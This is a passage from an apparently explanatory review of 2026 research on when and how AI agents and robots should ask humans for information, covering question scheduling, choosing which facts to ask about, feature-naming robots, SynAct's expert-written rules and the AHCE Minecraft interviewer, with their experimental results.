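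An agent with other work should sometimes ask sooner than one without, because it can work while it waits. Agents that share one person also can't rank their questions by urgency alone. Suppose task A is urgent but its missing fact is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its fact probably isn't. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C whose fact only the person knows, the person should start with B, because A's agent will probably find its answer in the meantime, leaving the person free for C.

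The paper's policy estimates the future cost of all the tasks from problems small enough to solve exactly:

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *V*<sub>*i*</sub> + Σ<sub>*i*<*j*</sub> (*V*<sub>*ij*</sub> − *V*<sub>*i*</sub> − *V*<sub>*j*</sub>).

*V*<sub>*i*</sub> is the lowest expected cost of task *i* if it has a person to itself, and *V*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the lowest expected cost of tasks *i* and *j* if they share one. The bracket is therefore the expected cost that sharing adds. For example, suppose two agents can only wait, delays cost them 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The task with the lower delay cost goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds 2. In each period, the policy picks the combination of searches, work and questions with the lowest total.

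In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method cost only 0.07% more on average than the best possible policy. It cost 18% less than always asking and 29% less than searching once before asking. Most of the savings come from weighing searches against questions. A version that ignored the cost of sharing cost only about 1% more with three or four tasks, but 12% more with 48.

The researchers also had OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol do purchasing tasks in which nobody had stated the latest acceptable delivery date. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the policy saved 11% compared with ignoring the price of sharing. The saving varied greatly across the ten sets of tasks, but 11% is close to the 9% that the mathematical model had predicted. A script played the person and always gave the right date, and the policy decided when to ask, so the experiment doesn't show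 when gpt-6.1-sol would have chosen to ask.

### Asking about the wrong facts

An agent that asks at a good moment can still ask about something that doesn't matter. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested this with 43 planning tasks, such as assigning passengers to vehicles. An operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. Some of these facts change the best plan, and many of those are paired with one that sounds just as important but doesn't change it. In one task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which changes the routes. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, but it would be back by then anyway.

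A fact can affect the result and still not be worth asking about. In a candy-blending task, using the true price of glucose syrup lowers the maximum profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, so the agent should ask about it.

Four frontier models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32% to 41% of the twins, which did not, so they were only slightly better at asking about the facts that mattered. Their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start.

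Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of a standard simulated operator's replies. The team used the sessions to make their simulated operator more realistic. Most tests of how agents ask questions have no such correction and may overstate how helpful human answers are.

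Pathak and Krishna's robot models asked narrow questions. The two that the researchers studied most closely never asked "What went wrong?" They mostly asked the person to confirm the cause the models already favoured, even right after answering that nobody could determine it. If three causes are equally likely, a reliable yes or no about one of them provides 0.92 bits of information, while a reliable answer to the open question provides 1.58. The wording made no difference in this test, because the scripted human's replies did not depend on it.

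But the wording of the reply did matter, so an open question gets more information only if the model can understand an answer in everyday words. When the human said something like "it kept sliding right out of the fingers" instead of naming a listed cause, Qwen's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and Cosmos3-Nano's from 77% to 48%. Two other models were about as accurate with either wording.

### A feature the demonstrations left unclear

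*Robots That Know What to Ask* describes a robot that uses the demonstrations it already has to decide what to ask. Suppose someone shows it several times how to carry a mug across a table. The mug is always upright, but its distance from a laptop varies a lot. From the demonstrations alone, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on the mug.

The robot proceeds in four steps:

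1. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, after a language model has removed features that are irrelevant to the task.
2. It compares this variation with simulations in which a feature either did or did not influence the movement, and finds the set of features that the person most probably neglected.
3. It names them, as in "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind.
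4. When it learns from all the demonstrations together, it gives each feature its own rationality coefficient. The coefficient for distance to the laptop is high in the new demonstrations and low in the old ones, and the other features get the reverse.

Twelve people tried this by guiding a real robot arm. Each also gave demonstrations after an unguided request and after watching the robot replay what it had learned. The reward change in the table compares the movements the robot preferred before and after the new demonstrations, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best available movements.

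| Request | Change in reward | Workload (0 to 100) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Replay of the robot's behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The difference in reward was statistically significant, though small. The differences in workload and preference could be chance.

Step 4 accounts for much of the gain. When the robot gave all the demonstrations equal weight, those that followed a named feature also made it slightly worse, by 0.017. When it applied the special weights in all three conditions, the differences between conditions could be due to chance. Naming the feature seems to help largely because the robot can then interpret the demonstration in light of what the person was paying attention to. Naming also affected people, who usually said they had emphasised the named feature, whereas after a replay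 they often picked the wrong one. In this study the robot always named the right feature, because the researchers chose it. A robot that relied on its own detection would sometimes direct people to the wrong one.

### A rule instead of a correction

In *SynAct*, Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026) ask the expert for a rule that an agent can reuse, rather than a correction that helps with only one task. To choose which decisions to show the expert, their system has the agent attempt each training task eight times and looks for situations where it took different actions on different attempts. The system then measures how many bits of information the action provides about the final outcome. If four attempts took one action and ended one way, and the other four took another action and ended another way, the score is 1 bit. If all eight ended the same way, the score is zero, even if the actions differed.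 The calculation doesn't require knowing the right answer, and it works even if every attempt failed, as long as they failed in different ways.

The expert sees the highest-scoring decisions together, then writes two to four lines of instructions and describes the mistake they prevent. If the agent later fails a task and a check finds that mistake in its attempt, the agent tries again with the instructions.

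Liu, Li and Klinkner tested four small and medium-sized models on database queries, crafting recipes, shell commands and customer service. Accuracy rose in all 16 combinations of model and task, by an average of 8.3 points after one round and 11.7 points in the best of up to ten rounds. The second figure overstates the gain because the best round was picked after the fact. Four other methods of learning from past attempts, with access to the same expert, each gained 1 point or less on average.

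The choice of decisions may not explain the success. In the final version of the test, random selection and the information score gave indistinguishable gains after one round. How the agent applies the rule has a clearer effect. Applying it to every database task turned 32 to 36 successes into failures. The system avoids this by leaving successful attempts alone, but it relies on the benchmark to report which attempts succeeded, and many real tasks have no such check.

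A strong language model, Claude Opus, was used in place of a human expert throughout. Nobody has tested whether a human specialist would write equally good rules from the same evidence, or how long that would take.

### Interviewing an expert in Minecraft

People served as the experts for AHCE, which Wang, He and Lu (2026) describe in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*. The system helps a language-model agent in Minecraft. The agent may not know, for example, that the best way to find stone is to dig down. If the agent fails more than three times, a second language model takes over and questions a human player. This second model can ask follow-up questions and turns the answers into a plan for the agent.

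The researchers used reinforcement learning to train this interviewer on general-knowledge questions that require several facts. It learned to look things up and combine the results. In Minecraft, it sent its requests to a person instead. Ten experienced players each worked through 15 tasks.

| Help available | Success on medium tasks | Success on hard tasks | Player's time per hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
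| None | 64% | 10% | None |
| Player reads the agent's log and gives advice | 86% | 68% | 310 seconds |
| Smaller interviewer (7 billion parameters) | 94% | 78% | 122 seconds |
| Larger interviewer (32 billion parameters) | 96% | 82% | 79 seconds |

A good interviewer saved people about three-quarters of their time and still got better results than raw advice. But no untrained model was tested in the same role, so the gain may come from sparing players the log and rewriting their advice as a plan, rather than from learning how to ask. The agent did not learn when to ask. Waiting for three failures instead of one before asking cut the player's share of the total time on one hard task from nearly 30% to 10%, but waiting longer made the agent fail much more often.

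### One form used well, or a choice of forms?

None of these systems chooses among forms of human answer case by case. The table shows what each one varies instead.

| Study | What the system varies | Form of the answer | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Whether to ask | An answer to the question | A stated accuracy or another model |
| Pathak and Krishna | Whether to act, read a sensor or ask | A sentence about the cause | A script |
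| Trinh and colleagues | When to ask, and about which gap | The missing information | A model, using answers people wrote |
| *When Should AI Agents Ask?* | When to ask, and whose question goes first | The missing fact | A script |
| Tang and colleagues | Which facts to ask about | The missing fact | 19 people, then a simulation based on them |
| *Robots That Know What to Ask* | Which feature to name | A demonstration | 12 people |
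| SynAct | Which decisions to show | A reusable rule | Claude Opus |
| AHCE | What to ask, and whether to follow up | Free text | 10 people |

AHCE comes closest to choosing a form of feedback, because its interviewer can ask for a single fact at one impasse and a strategy at another. But the researchers measured only whether the tasks succeeded and how long people spent, not whether the questions suited the problem. SynAct has a second mode, in which an expert who is still available corrects one decision in the current task instead of writing a rule. The designer picks the mode, and the system picks which tasks to send to the expert. Pathak and Krishna's robot weighs its options by expected cost, much like the rule for choosing a form for each case, but its options are different sources of information, only one of which is a person.

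Comments from the people who guided the robot arm suggest that the best form of request may depend on who is answering as well as on the case. One preferred the replay because they found it easier to make a small change to a movement the robot already knew. Another preferred the named feature because they could concentrate on one thing at a time. A third chose the unguided request because knowing what confused the robot made them think harder about how to show it.
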